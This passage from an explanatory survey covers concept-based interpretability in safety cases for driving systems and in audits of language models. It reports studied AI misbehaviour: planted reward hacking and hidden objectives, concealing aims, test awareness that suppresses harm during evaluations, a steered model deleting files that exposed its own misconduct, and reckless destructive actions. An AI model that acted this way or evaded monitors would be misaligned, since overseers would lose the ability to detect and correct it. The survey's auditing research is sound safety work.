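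The two studies partly disagree about what it means for the random-walk model to have a map. Vafa and colleagues define it by the routes a model accepts, by which this model falls short regardless of its activations. Beckmann and colleagues define it by what the activations represent and how the model uses them. The difference should matter to engineers, because a model without a map needs to learn the streets, while the random-walk model may need more practice on long trips.

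The orbit model has a different shortcoming. A model can accurately track a state, such as the position of a taxi or a planet, without having learned the law that governs how that state changes. A probe that reads the state correctly at every step therefore gives little evidence about whether the model would succeed on a new problem that requires the law.

Both gaps are hard to see in ordinary test data. The taxi model's position signal weakened when at least 60 moves had been made and at least 20 remained, but only about 0.1% of positions in rides like those it trained on meet both conditions. A probe could fail at every such position and still score 99.9%.

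## Concept explanations in the safety assessment of vision and driving systems

In the taxi experiments, researchers could trace rare failures because they had the full map and the true position after every move. People who assess a real car have neither and rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Several researchers have proposed concept-based explanations as part of that evidence, and one group has tried them in a moving car.

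### What a safety case has to show

When engineers write software by hand, they can compare the program with its specification. A network that detects pedestrians has no full specification, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are pedestrians. Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, call the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify the semantic gap. They adopt a general scheme for arguing that a learned component is safe despite this gap. Its main claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in a defined context, and five further claims support it:

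- the requirements leave out nothing important
- the training and test data are good enough
- the design suits the task
- tests demonstrate the required performance
- the system detects failures in operation and limits their consequences

Accuracy on a test set supports the fourth claim, but it doesn't show whether the component succeeds for reasons that will also hold on other roads. Concept evidence might help to show this.

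The standards for road vehicles require such an argument, but as Costa de Araujo and colleagues describe them, they don't specifically require concept evidence. ISO 26262 requires an argument that a system is functionally safe. Under ISO 21448, the argument must show that wrong outputs from a learned component won't lead to dangerous behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, was still in preparation in 2024, so its final text may give more detail on suitable evidence. Costa de Araujo and colleagues complain that the standards then in force lacked comprehensive guidance for learned systems. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, an article for the robotaxi company Motional, Tomov (2026) still wrote only that concept explanations "could" become a requirement.

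### Checking a rule that people can state in words

Many safety requirements begin as everyday knowledge, such as the example in Schwalbe's *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022) that "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". If a camera picture contains a pair of eyes, they probably belong to a person or an animal, and the car should not drive into it. But a typical detector only outputs a few classes, such as "person" and "car", and "eye" is not one of them, so nobody can check the rule from its outputs alone.

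Schwalbe attaches a small linear model to one of the detector's layers and trains it on a few pictures in which people have marked the eyes. It works like a probe but also locates the eyes in the picture. The detector doesn't change. A monitor can then compare where the linear model finds eyes with where the detector detects an obstacle.

Because both give degrees of confidence, Schwalbe uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. In one common version, if "eye" has the value *a* and "obstacle" the value *b*, the rule "if there is an eye, there is an obstacle" has the value

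min(1, 1 − *a* + *b*).

If the scores at the same place are 0.9 for an eye and 0.95 for an obstacle, the rule gets the full value of 1. If the obstacle score is only 0.2, the rule gets 0.3, and the monitor can raise an alarm without information about what is really in front of the car. In Schwalbe's experiments, such rule values revealed a substantial number of errors while the detector was running.

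An alarm can mean that the detector missed a person or that the probe responded to something other than an eye. Slowing down may be sensible in either case. A more serious problem occurs when the network fails to register a pedestrian at all. Then *a* and *b* are both close to 0, the rule gets a value of 1, and no alarm is raised. This is likely to happen because the probe and the detector share the same early layers. If glare removes the pedestrian's face and outline from those layers, both will miss the pedestrian.

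Rule checks are therefore best at finding contradictions, where one part of the network contains information that another part has lost or does not use. To pass, the detector only has to report an obstacle wherever there are eyes, whether or not it uses the eyes to find people.

Schwalbe sorts the errors of such networks into poor generalisation, lack of robustness and faulty internal logic. New images can reveal poor generalisation and perturbed images can reveal a lack of robustness, while concept methods are mainly used to examine the logic. Besides checking rules, she uses them to test whether a network represents the concepts its task requires, whether its representation stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as a person's size, and whether related concepts have similar directions. These tests provide evidence that the network encodes a concept, but they are only as reliable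 as the probes. Probes for everyday objects did little better than guessing when Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues changed the background, so a safety case that relies on an eye probe also needs evidence that the probe detects eyes.

Manufacturers also replace their detectors. *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) compared three object detectors of different designs and found that they learned similar concepts at similar relative depths. This helps an assessor judge roughly which layer to examine in a new detector. The old detector's results don't apply to the new one, though, because two networks can both represent heads and legs and still differ in when they report a person.

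### A traffic-sign classifier with named concepts

Costa de Araujo and colleagues build the concepts into the component, as a concept bottleneck model, so they don't need separate probes. Their example is a driving assistant that hands control back to the driver when it recognises a German Roadwork sign. The most dangerous error is to miss the sign, so the most important measure is recall, the share of real Roadwork signs that the classifier finds.

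Forty-three concepts describe 43 classes of traffic sign. The concepts fall into five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. A Roadwork sign, for example, is white and triangular, with a red border and a construction-site symbol. One network predicts these concepts from the picture, and a second network classifies the sign from the concepts alone.

This allows a more detailed safety case. The original requirement is that the system shall detect Roadwork signs, which engineers would normally turn into minimum values for recall and precision. Costa de Araujo and colleagues add a minimum recall for each of the four concepts that define the sign. For the claim about failures in operation, they propose that every prediction must have exactly one main colour and one shape, at most one border colour, and at most three numbers and three symbols. The system could flag a prediction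 that breaks these rules, such as a sign that is both round and triangular.

They trained the bottleneck model 50 times, along with an ordinary classifier of the same type as the first network. The bottleneck model averaged 97.34% accuracy, against 99.06% for the ordinary classifier, so it made nearly three times as many errors. For Roadwork signs, its recall was about 2% lower. To accept the bottleneck model, an assessor would have to believe that the concepts help engineers find and repair enough faults to make up for the additional signs it misses.

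The best bottleneck model misclassified only one Roadwork sign, labelling it Yield. Its first network correctly detected white, triangular and a red border but missed the construction-site symbol, and a white triangle with a red border and no symbol is a Yield sign. An engineer can tell from these concept values that the network's detection of that symbol needs checking, which a wrong answer from the ordinary classifier wouldn't show.

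However, the proposed rules would not have caught this mistake. The prediction has one main colour, one shape, one border colour and no symbols, all of which the rules allow. In another example, the model classified a badly degraded picture of an ice warning sign as a Keep Right sign and predicted the concepts blue, round and arrow, which also satisfy every rule. Rules of this kind can detect only combinations that no real sign has, so they miss mistakes that turn one real sign into another.

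Costa de Araujo and colleagues also propose measuring the severity of a failure by its Hamming distance, the number of concept values that are wrong. The distance is 7 for the ice sign and 1 for the Roadwork sign, so the error that matters most to the driving assistant gets the lowest possible severity score. The distance shows how badly the model misread a picture, which helps to find poor pictures, but the danger depends on which sign was misread.

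Further evidence comes from a comparison of concepts and answers for 12,630 test pictures:

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign right** | 12,288 | 57 |
| **Sign wrong** | 0 | 285 |

The model never named the wrong sign when it had identified all the concepts correctly. Costa de Araujo and colleagues take this as an indication of internal coherence. But each class has its own combination of concepts, so the second network only has to learn which of 43 combinations belongs to which sign. The absence of errors shows that it learned this, but not that the first network detects each concept by looking at the relevant part of the sign.

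There is some reason to doubt that the network recognises each concept separately. The researchers assigned concepts to classes, not to individual pictures, so every picture of a Roadwork sign has the same four labels. A network could get all four right by recognising the whole sign and then producing its list of concepts. The errors on the ice sign fit this suspicion, because the wrong concepts were exactly those of a different sign. If the network does work this way, good recall for "triangular" and "construction site" adds no evidence beyond good recall for "Roadwork". One could test this by editing the pictures, for example by putting the construction-site symbol on a round blue sign, and checking whether the model still outputs "construction site".

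### Comparing a decision with typical ones

Rules and named concepts require people to say in advance what a good decision looks like. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues instead compare each of a network's decisions with those the network usually makes. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), works on an already trained image classifier. PCX's prototypes are typical patterns of concept use, whereas ProtoPNet stores image patches.

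1. For each training picture of a class, compute the relevance of every unit in a layer, meaning its contribution to the prediction. Dreyer and colleagues treat each unit as a concept and use Concept Relevance Propagation to show where in the picture it matters.
2. Look for groups of pictures with similar lists of relevances. The centre of each group is a prototype. The class "flamingo", for example, has one prototype for flamingos standing in water.
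3. For a new picture, calculate how likely its list of relevances is, given these groups. If it is very unlikely, flag the decision.
4. Subtract the closest prototype from the new list to see which concepts the network used more or less than usual.

In one example, the network relied on feathers about as much as usual when it recognised a flamingo. Water contributed 2.0 percentage points more than in the prototype, and the colour red 3.0 points less. The flamingo was rather pale and had a lot of water around it, and the decision was only slightly unusual.

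The likelihood comes from a Gaussian mixture model, which describes each group by a bell curve in many dimensions. If ν is the new list of relevances, its likelihood is

*p*(ν) = λ₁*N*(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂*N*(ν; μ₂, Σ₂) + … ,

where μ is the centre of a group, Σ describes how much and in which directions the group spreads, and λ is the group's share of the class. A deviation therefore counts for more if the concept's relevance normally varies little. Suppose that the relevance of red has a standard deviation of 1 point in its group and varies independently of the other concepts. A value 3 points below the centre then makes the decision about 90 times less likely (*e*^(3²/2)) than one at the centre. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the factor is only about 1.6.

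Dreyer and colleagues tested whether PCX can tell unusual cases from ordinary ones. They measured this by AUC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen unusual case as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. In one test, the unusual cases were pictures from a different but related class, such as another species of cat, and PCX scored between 71% and 83%, depending on the network. When it used activations instead of relevances, it scored only 54% to 61%.

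In another test, networks trained to recognise birds received pictures of places, textures and objects other than birds. PCX scored 98.0% on average at detecting these pictures, and the best of three older methods scored 92.0%. For networks trained on two other collections of pictures, one of the older methods did slightly better. PCX is therefore competitive with the older methods, and it also shows which concepts led it to flag a picture. Its best score comes from the easier task, since a picture of a place has little in common with a bird. A driving system would more often have to notice an unusual pedestrian than a picture from an unrelated collection.

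The alarm also needs a threshold. If a system makes ten decisions a second and the threshold flags 5% of ordinary ones, it will produce 1,800 false alarms an hour. Dreyer and colleagues tested on photographs from general collections, not on driving, so the number of alarms a car would produce is unknown.

A decision that resembles the prototypes may still be wrong, because the prototypes describe what the network usually does. For the class "carton", the most relevant concept in the prototype was a grey Chinese watermark that covered many of the training pictures, so a new decision that relies on the watermark looks normal. A blurry picture from an unrelated collection passed as a normal "Windsor tie", because many of the training pictures for that class were blurry and the network had learned to use blur.

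Whether a decision counts as normal also depends on how many prototypes the analysis allows. Dreyer and colleagues found a cluster of unusual training pictures of cats sitting in cartons, where the network was using the cats as evidence for "carton". When they allowed more prototypes, one of them represented these pictures. The same decision then counted as typical, although the network had not changed.

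For this reason, Dreyer and colleagues recommend that people examine the prototypes before using them to approve decisions automatically. This is practical because each class has only a few prototypes, and it is how the researchers found the watermark. A person who sees a normal pattern also has to consider whether the network failed to detect something. If a driving system fails to detect a cyclist, the explanation for its decision to drive on may look just like the explanation it would produce on an empty road.

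### A concept display in a self-driving car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) tested concept explanations from their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) on a Motional robotaxi with a safety driver at the wheel. Their paper, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, appeared first as a preprint and then in *Nature* in September 2026.

The car has a learned planner that turns data from cameras and laser sensors into an internal summary of the surroundings and then chooses a path. The researchers insert CW-Net between these two steps. It converts the summary into values for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner has to base the path on these values. The driver sees the concepts on a display. In effect, this adds a concept bottleneck to an existing planner. In a parallel version, CW-Net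 reads the summary but its concepts don't influence the path.

According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples of traffic scenes and trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions. Tomov, one of the researchers, writes that its driving performance was within 1% of leading planners'.

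According to MIT News, the large data set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. CW-Net can still be wrong about a particular scene. In the bottleneck version, if it wrongly reports a stopped vehicle and the car brakes because of that, the display still correctly shows why the car braked. The misread speed sign discussed by Jacovi and colleagues is the same kind of case. In the parallel version, a wrong report may be unrelated to what the car does.

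As in other concept bottlenecks, a concept's value may carry more information than its name suggests. If the last part of the planner receives exact values rather than yes or no, a value of 0.6 for "approaching stopped vehicle" might usually occur with a real stopped vehicle and 0.5 with a parked one. A driver who reads only the name would then miss some of the information the planner uses.

### Three unexpected stops

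The preprint describes three incidents in which the car's behaviour was easy to misinterpret. In one, the car stopped for parked cars. It was running the parallel version, so the display, like a probe, could show which concepts CW-Net found in the planner's summary but not that these concepts made the car stop.

In another incident, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the reason. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. Tomov writes that this explanation allowed the researchers to understand and eventually fix the problem.

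The display didn't show what in the scene resembled a stopped vehicle. Tomov attributes the phantom vehicle to the planner's training data, which is plausible but could be said of almost any mistake a learned system can make. To find the cause, one would have to keep changing one thing at a time, as with the cone, until the reading disappears.

The third incident is the most important for safety. The car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, so the driver believed the planner had detected the cyclist. But the display indicated that the planner was not responding to the cyclist. Further analysis showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and rule-based safety systems had overruled it and stopped the car. After seeing the display, the driver became more careful around the cyclist.

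If the method often misses a concept, that concept's absence from such a display is weak evidence, so an assessor would need to know how reliably CW-Net reports cyclists that the planner does register. The planned path is much stronger evidence because it shows what the planner would have done.

The accounts of the cause also differ slightly. MIT News writes that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist. Tomov writes that the vehicle did detect the cyclist but that the planner didn't use the detection in its decisions. Both could describe the same fault, but an engineer would need to know whether the information never reached the planner, was missing from its summary or was lost at the bottleneck, since each requires a different repair. Tomov adds that the planner was an early experimental version with known gaps, so the incident is weak evidence about Motional's current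 cars.

An assessor who looked only at behaviour would have recorded a series of safe stops and might have credited them to the planner. But a safety case often relies on two layers of protection. Suppose the planner and the backup system each fail to stop for one cyclist in a thousand, and their failures are independent. Both then fail once in a million encounters. If the planner never responds to cyclists, the car depends on the backup alone and fails once in a thousand encounters. Tests in which the car stops every time can't easily distinguish these two cases, but a record of which component caused each stop can. Such a record doesn't require concepts, though the display gave the driver a reason to be suspicious.

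### What people learned from the display

Three incidents with a professional driver can't show whether the display helps people in general. MIT News also reports larger online simulation studies in which nonexperts saw driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. The explanations significantly improved their predictions of what the car would do.

This is better evidence than most explanation methods have, because it concerns what people expect the car to do and not just whether they like the explanation. But people may believe a display that is wrong. If it reads "approaching stopped vehicle", they will naturally doubt that the car stopped for a cone, whether or not the displayed concept made it stop. In *HIVE*, explanations made people more inclined to trust a model even when its prediction was wrong. A demanding test would include cases where the displayed concept had no influence on the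 car, which can happen in the parallel version, and count how often people notice.

Knowing the concept is also not enough to predict the car's behaviour. A driver who has seen the phantom vehicle knows that the car may brake on an empty road when the display shows "approaching stopped vehicle". But the display doesn't show what triggers that reading, so the driver can't tell where it will appear next.

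## Concept evidence in the safety evaluation of language models

People who evaluate language models worry most about aims that don't show in a model's answers, so they often can't check an explanation by direct observation, as a driver can when a display reads "approaching stopped vehicle". Researchers can create a case with a known answer by training a hidden aim into a model and asking other people to find it.

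### Searching for a planted behaviour

In 2025, Samuel Marks and others staged such an audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model had the objective of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how its work is scored, and they had trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

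Four teams are too few to show how often an audit would succeed. Even if teams like these succeeded only 30% of the time, at least three out of four would succeed in about 8% of such experiments. The same people can't repeat the audit, because they now know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56 models.

Researchers trained a version of the language model Llama 3.3 70B for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two methods of teaching the behaviour and two methods of discouraging confessions. The behaviours include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and inventing citations about AI safety. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. To discourage confessions, the researchers showed each model answers that didn't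 give the behaviour away. In the stronger method, they also showed it confessions as examples of what to avoid.

The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses about what is hidden. An audit counts as a success if any of the ten is right, which is a lenient standard. With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful additions were tools that use another language model to write many varied prompts. One of these tools, which has the model under test continue raw text outside the chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

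White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessions. On models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training, success stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with these tools than without them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit overall.

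One exception involved models that are sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On one of these models, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the model's answers confirmed the bias. An SAE wasn't necessary, since two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

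A relevant feature helps little if the investigator doesn't know how to use it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produces the answers the tests expect. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) showed the investigating agent a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and expect it may narrow as agents become more capable.

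Concept evidence also depends on the choice of inputs. The SAE tool displays the features that are active on 50 general prompts. No white-box tool helped to find the hidden behaviour of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. This may be because nothing in a general prompt suggests that the user works at Anthropic, so the relevant features would not become active.

These results come from one base model, and the researchers trained each behaviour into it separately as a final step. Such narrow training tends to change a small, readable part of a model's activations, so an aim that developed gradually during ordinary training might be harder to find.

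### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A developer who audits a new model before release doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes what the company believed was the first white-box audit of a leading language model before release. The audit focused on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

During training, the model wrote more and more often that a scenario looked like a test, and in those cases it rarely did anything harmful. Discarding those cases and scoring the rest works only if the model always writes it down when it suspects a scenario is a test. Anthropic wanted to know whether recognising a test also affects the model's behaviour when the model doesn't write this down.

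The researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the model with the finished one. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen on scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Four features near the top of these lists caught their attention:

- "Fake or suspicious content", which makes words like "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely
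- "Fictional content and entities"
- "Machine-generated text", which favours "lorem", the start of a common placeholder text
- "Rationalism and AI safety", which is active on text about that movement and its websites

A language model wrote most of the labels in the audit, but people wrote these four after looking at passages that activate the features and at the words the features make more likely. The same lists also contained "Word fragments and partial tokens" and "Colons after JSON field names in schemas", so singling out these four took human judgement. None of the four labels mentions being tested. Reading the features as evaluation awareness is an interpretation, which the researchers then tested by intervening.

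They added six more SAE features and four directions from pairs of contrasting prompts. In one pair, the first prompt describes an AI being tested through a simulated conversation, and the second describes an AI having a conversation. They then steered the model away from each direction in turn on 100 tempting scenarios.

Without steering, the model wrote that it suspected a test in more than 80% of the scenarios and misbehaved in none. Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made it mention a test much less often. Inhibiting some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. In one case, it deleted files that would have exposed its own misconduct. Without steering, it had firmly refused in that scenario and hadn't mentioned a test, which suggests that recognizing a test can affect the model's behavior even when it doesn't write about it.

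Strong steering can disrupt any model, so Anthropic also inhibited ten randomly chosen SAE features. This had a smaller effect on how often the model mentioned a test, and the model never misbehaved. The control is convincing for the largest effects but less so for the many directions with misbehavior rates between 1% and 5%, because a model that misbehaves 3% of the time would still show no misbehavior in 100 scenarios about 5% of the time. The researchers also matched the strength of the random features only to that of the other SAE features, not to that of the four directions from contrasting prompts, one of which led to the deleted files.

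It is harder to tell whether the directions represent recognition of a test. A feature that promotes "fraud" and "suspicious" might represent suspicion of wrongdoing in general. Many of the scenarios involve fraud or a cover-up, so inhibiting this feature could make the model less wary of the request, whether or not it takes the scenario for a test. In a separate audit with the feature inhibited, the model trained a system on data marked "DO NOT USE" and wrote that this violated the policy. It evidently still recognised the violation, but that doesn't show it now believed the scenario was real. One way to investigate would be to inhibit the same feature on harmful requests that look nothing like a test. If the model became equally compliant there, the feature would have more to do with caution than with evaluation awareness.

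Anthropic also examined the features' role without steering, using 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. Steering shows that these directions can change what the model does, but the weak prediction suggests that they explain only a small part of why it misbehaves on some occasions and not others.

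The company concluded that its tests may underestimate how often the model would act harmfully in real use. It also noted that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than earlier models even with these directions inhibited. On the 100 scenarios, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time. This comparison puts the newer model at a disadvantage, because the older one kept whatever test awareness it had.

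### Later system cards

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated the inhibition experiments and included tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge. Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on Anthropic's measure of written test awareness. But Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* on the blog thezvi, quotes the card's statement that the model can often tell tests from real use without writing that it has done so. He expects later models to get better at this and to write about it less. If so, a falling rate of written awareness will be a poor sign of whether the tests still work.

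With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used internal evidence during training. The researchers chose concepts in advance, including reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress, and found SAE features for them. According to *Section 4b*, hugobowne's notes on the card, an automated system then regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training to look for these features. This can cover far more text than people could read, but it looks only for the chosen concepts.

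hugobowne notes in *White-Box Interpretability* that the researchers used gradients to find out which features mattered to an output. Like the sensitivities in TCAV, these gradients estimate the effect of a small change in a feature. The features' labels include "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

Labels like these make it tempting to describe a model's state of mind. Anthropic writes that the later Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". If true, this is useful because a model that misjudges an action needs different training from one that recognises the problem and proceeds anyway.

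How strongly an active feature supports the conclusion that a model represents its action as wrong depends on what else activates the feature. A feature for "security bypass" should be active in any model that represents what it is doing while it gets around a security control, whether or not it represents this as wrong. A feature for guilt would be better evidence, though it may be active only because the transcript resembles stories in which people do wrong. It would help to know whether the feature stays inactive when the model performs the same technical steps with permission.

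For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no results from activations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures evaluation awareness from the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. In a simulation based on 54,218 internal coding tasks, this text showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol.

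That comparison removes only written awareness, the weakness Anthropic had tried to address in Claude Sonnet 4.5. This weakness may matter more for Astra, because OpenAI found that it controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor and is less likely to write down incriminating information. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found written test awareness in 41.1% of its samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weak evidence about the model either way.

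In response to the decline, OpenAI calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought and is investigating ways to monitor activations. The post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar worry, arguing that Anthropic still underestimates evaluation awareness. It adds that many of the evaluators are models from the same family, so their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions.

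### Asking another model to describe the activations

SAE features give an auditor a list of concepts, which can't show relationships such as who is deceiving whom. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences, which can express them.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested one on a model trained to play Taboo, a game in which the model must help the user guess a secret word without using it. From the activations, the oracle could identify the model's goal and the secret word, "tree".

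The researchers train an oracle on questions with known answers. Some concern conversations, some are classification tasks, and others require the oracle to predict the text just before or after the activations it receives. Karvonen and colleagues found that more varied training helped, and they deliberately tested the oracles on problems very different from the training data.

Evaluators who know the secret word can check the oracle's answer, but the oracle may have inferred a correct answer from the Taboo model's clues. If the model has given clues about leaves, bark and shade, its activations carry a good deal of information about that text, so the oracle might reconstruct the clues and guess "tree", as any reader would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion confound and gives it as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. One check is to give the same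 text to an ordinary language model. If that model guesses the word just as often, the oracle's correct answers don't show that it can find anything the text doesn't already reveal. The paper also proposes better training conversations and the use of activations from several layers and words at once, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better self-supervised training task.

In the AuditBench audits, activation oracles were one of the two strongest white-box tools. They did better than ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours and detected the scepticism about regulation in 14 of 16 runs.

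A natural-language autoencoder learns without questions and answers. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes its two parts, both language models. The verbalizer turns an activation vector *h* into a written description. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces a vector *ĥ*. Training makes *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible, so the description serves the same purpose as the list of active features in an SAE. Because nobody chooses the concepts beforehand, a description can include something the researchers hadn't thought of. Fraser-Taliente and others, who developed the method, tested it on three Claude models and found the descriptions readable and informative.

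The usual score is the fraction of variance explained. If *h̄* is the average activation vector, it is

1 − (sum of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) ÷ (sum of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²).

This score can miss factual errors, as an invented example shows. Suppose the activations vary by 100 units in total and the reconstruction leaves an error of 20, for a score of 0.80. In the text, Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, and the information about who has which job accounts for 1 of the 100 units. A description that omits this information scores 0.79, and one that swaps the jobs scores 0.76, because twice the distance gives four times the squared error. Training therefore favours the correct description only slightly, and an auditor cannot tell from a score of 0.76 that the description has swapped the jobs.

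An invented detail may carry no penalty if the reconstructor ignores it. A text can be specific enough to identify an activation vector without explaining it, as the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests. The developers checked descriptions against the text the model had read. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that the descriptions contained demonstrably false claims about this text, at a rate that did not fall with further training.

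This kind of check works only for claims about the input. A claim that the model plans to conceal an error, the kind safety evaluators care most about, can't be compared with any passage. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore built tests around auditing tasks, in which the descriptions have to reveal knowledge the model hasn't expressed, show whether a hint misled it, or show that it made something up without saying so.

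Performance on every test improved early in training, but longer training could make some auditing results worse. One would expect this if better reconstruction and better auditing are only partly the same goal. Bazzani and Mossing also gave the autoencoders activations from several layers and positions, and reduced the number of false claims.

### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

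Oracles and natural-language autoencoders depend on a second model's choice of words. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues) introduced the "Jacobian lens", a method that takes the words from the vocabulary of the model under study. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the lens measures the effect of activations on what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts.

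A simplified example, a layer with only two activations, shows what the averaging does. In one context, raising them slightly would change the later score for the word "France" at rates of 3 and 1. In another, the rates are 1 and −1, so the average is (2, 0). Raising the second activation increases the score in one context and decreases it in the other, so its effects cancel, and only the first activation has a consistent connection with "France". If a new text produces the activations (2, 5), the reading for "France" is 2 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 4. A high reading means that the model is ready to use the word, even if it never does.

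Gurnee and colleagues call the representations they find this way the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" theory from neuroscience, in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest stays automatic. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the work with one of the researchers while it was in progress, and their questions led to some of the findings.

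The evidence that the model uses these representations comes from interventions as well as readings. Anthropic reports that once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still conversed normally but lost what the company calls its higher-order cognitive functions. These findings are stronger evidence than a set of examples because they connect a representation to several things the model can do with it.

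An auditor might be able to look in the J-space for a suspicion that the model has but hasn't written down. But Anthropic reports that the model doesn't need the J-space for most of what it does, including fluent speech and the recall of simple facts. A harmful habit that, like grammar, involves no deliberate steps might therefore leave no trace there.

### When a simple probe does better

New tools need to be compared with simpler ones, and SAEs have done badly in such comparisons. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) that SAEs did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests when the requests differed from those in the training data. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

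One possible reason is that an SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, so a probe trained on its features has less information than one trained directly on the activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), probes on SAE features also did worse on average than standard ones. Simpler methods achieved similar results to SAEs in finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, two uses for which SAEs had at first looked promising.

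The comparison is fair for harmful requests, because people can label thousands of them. An SAE might still be useful when nobody knows what to label. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the SAE drew attention to "Machine-generated text", a concept few people would have thought to train a probe for. However, features from networks with random weights can be just as easy to describe, so an interesting label doesn't show that training put the concept there. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of their own study, Kantamneni and colleagues leave open the possibility that some future form of SAE will prove useful, but distinguish this from the claim that current ones are good.

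### Labelling real deception

Researchers train a probe for harmful requests on requests that people have labelled. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't have the examples they would need for deception by the model itself. Researchers can reliably measure a detector's accuracy only if people can confidently label the test cases as deceptive or honest.

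It is difficult to tell whether a model's false statement is strategic deception. Suppose a model reports that it has run a set of tests when it hasn't. It may have intended to mislead the user, but it may also have misread its own record or continued a familiar pattern of text in which programmers report that the tests passed. The transcript can look the same in all three cases, but only the first is strategic deception, and the detector is supposed to distinguish it from the other two.

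Researchers can instruct or train a model to lie, which makes the labels more certain, but the detector may then learn to recognise the instruction or the training instead of lying. Wrong labels also distort the evaluation. If 20% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect detector scores 80%, while one that repeats the labellers' mistakes can score 100%. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss several workarounds, which they consider valuable but insufficient on their own.

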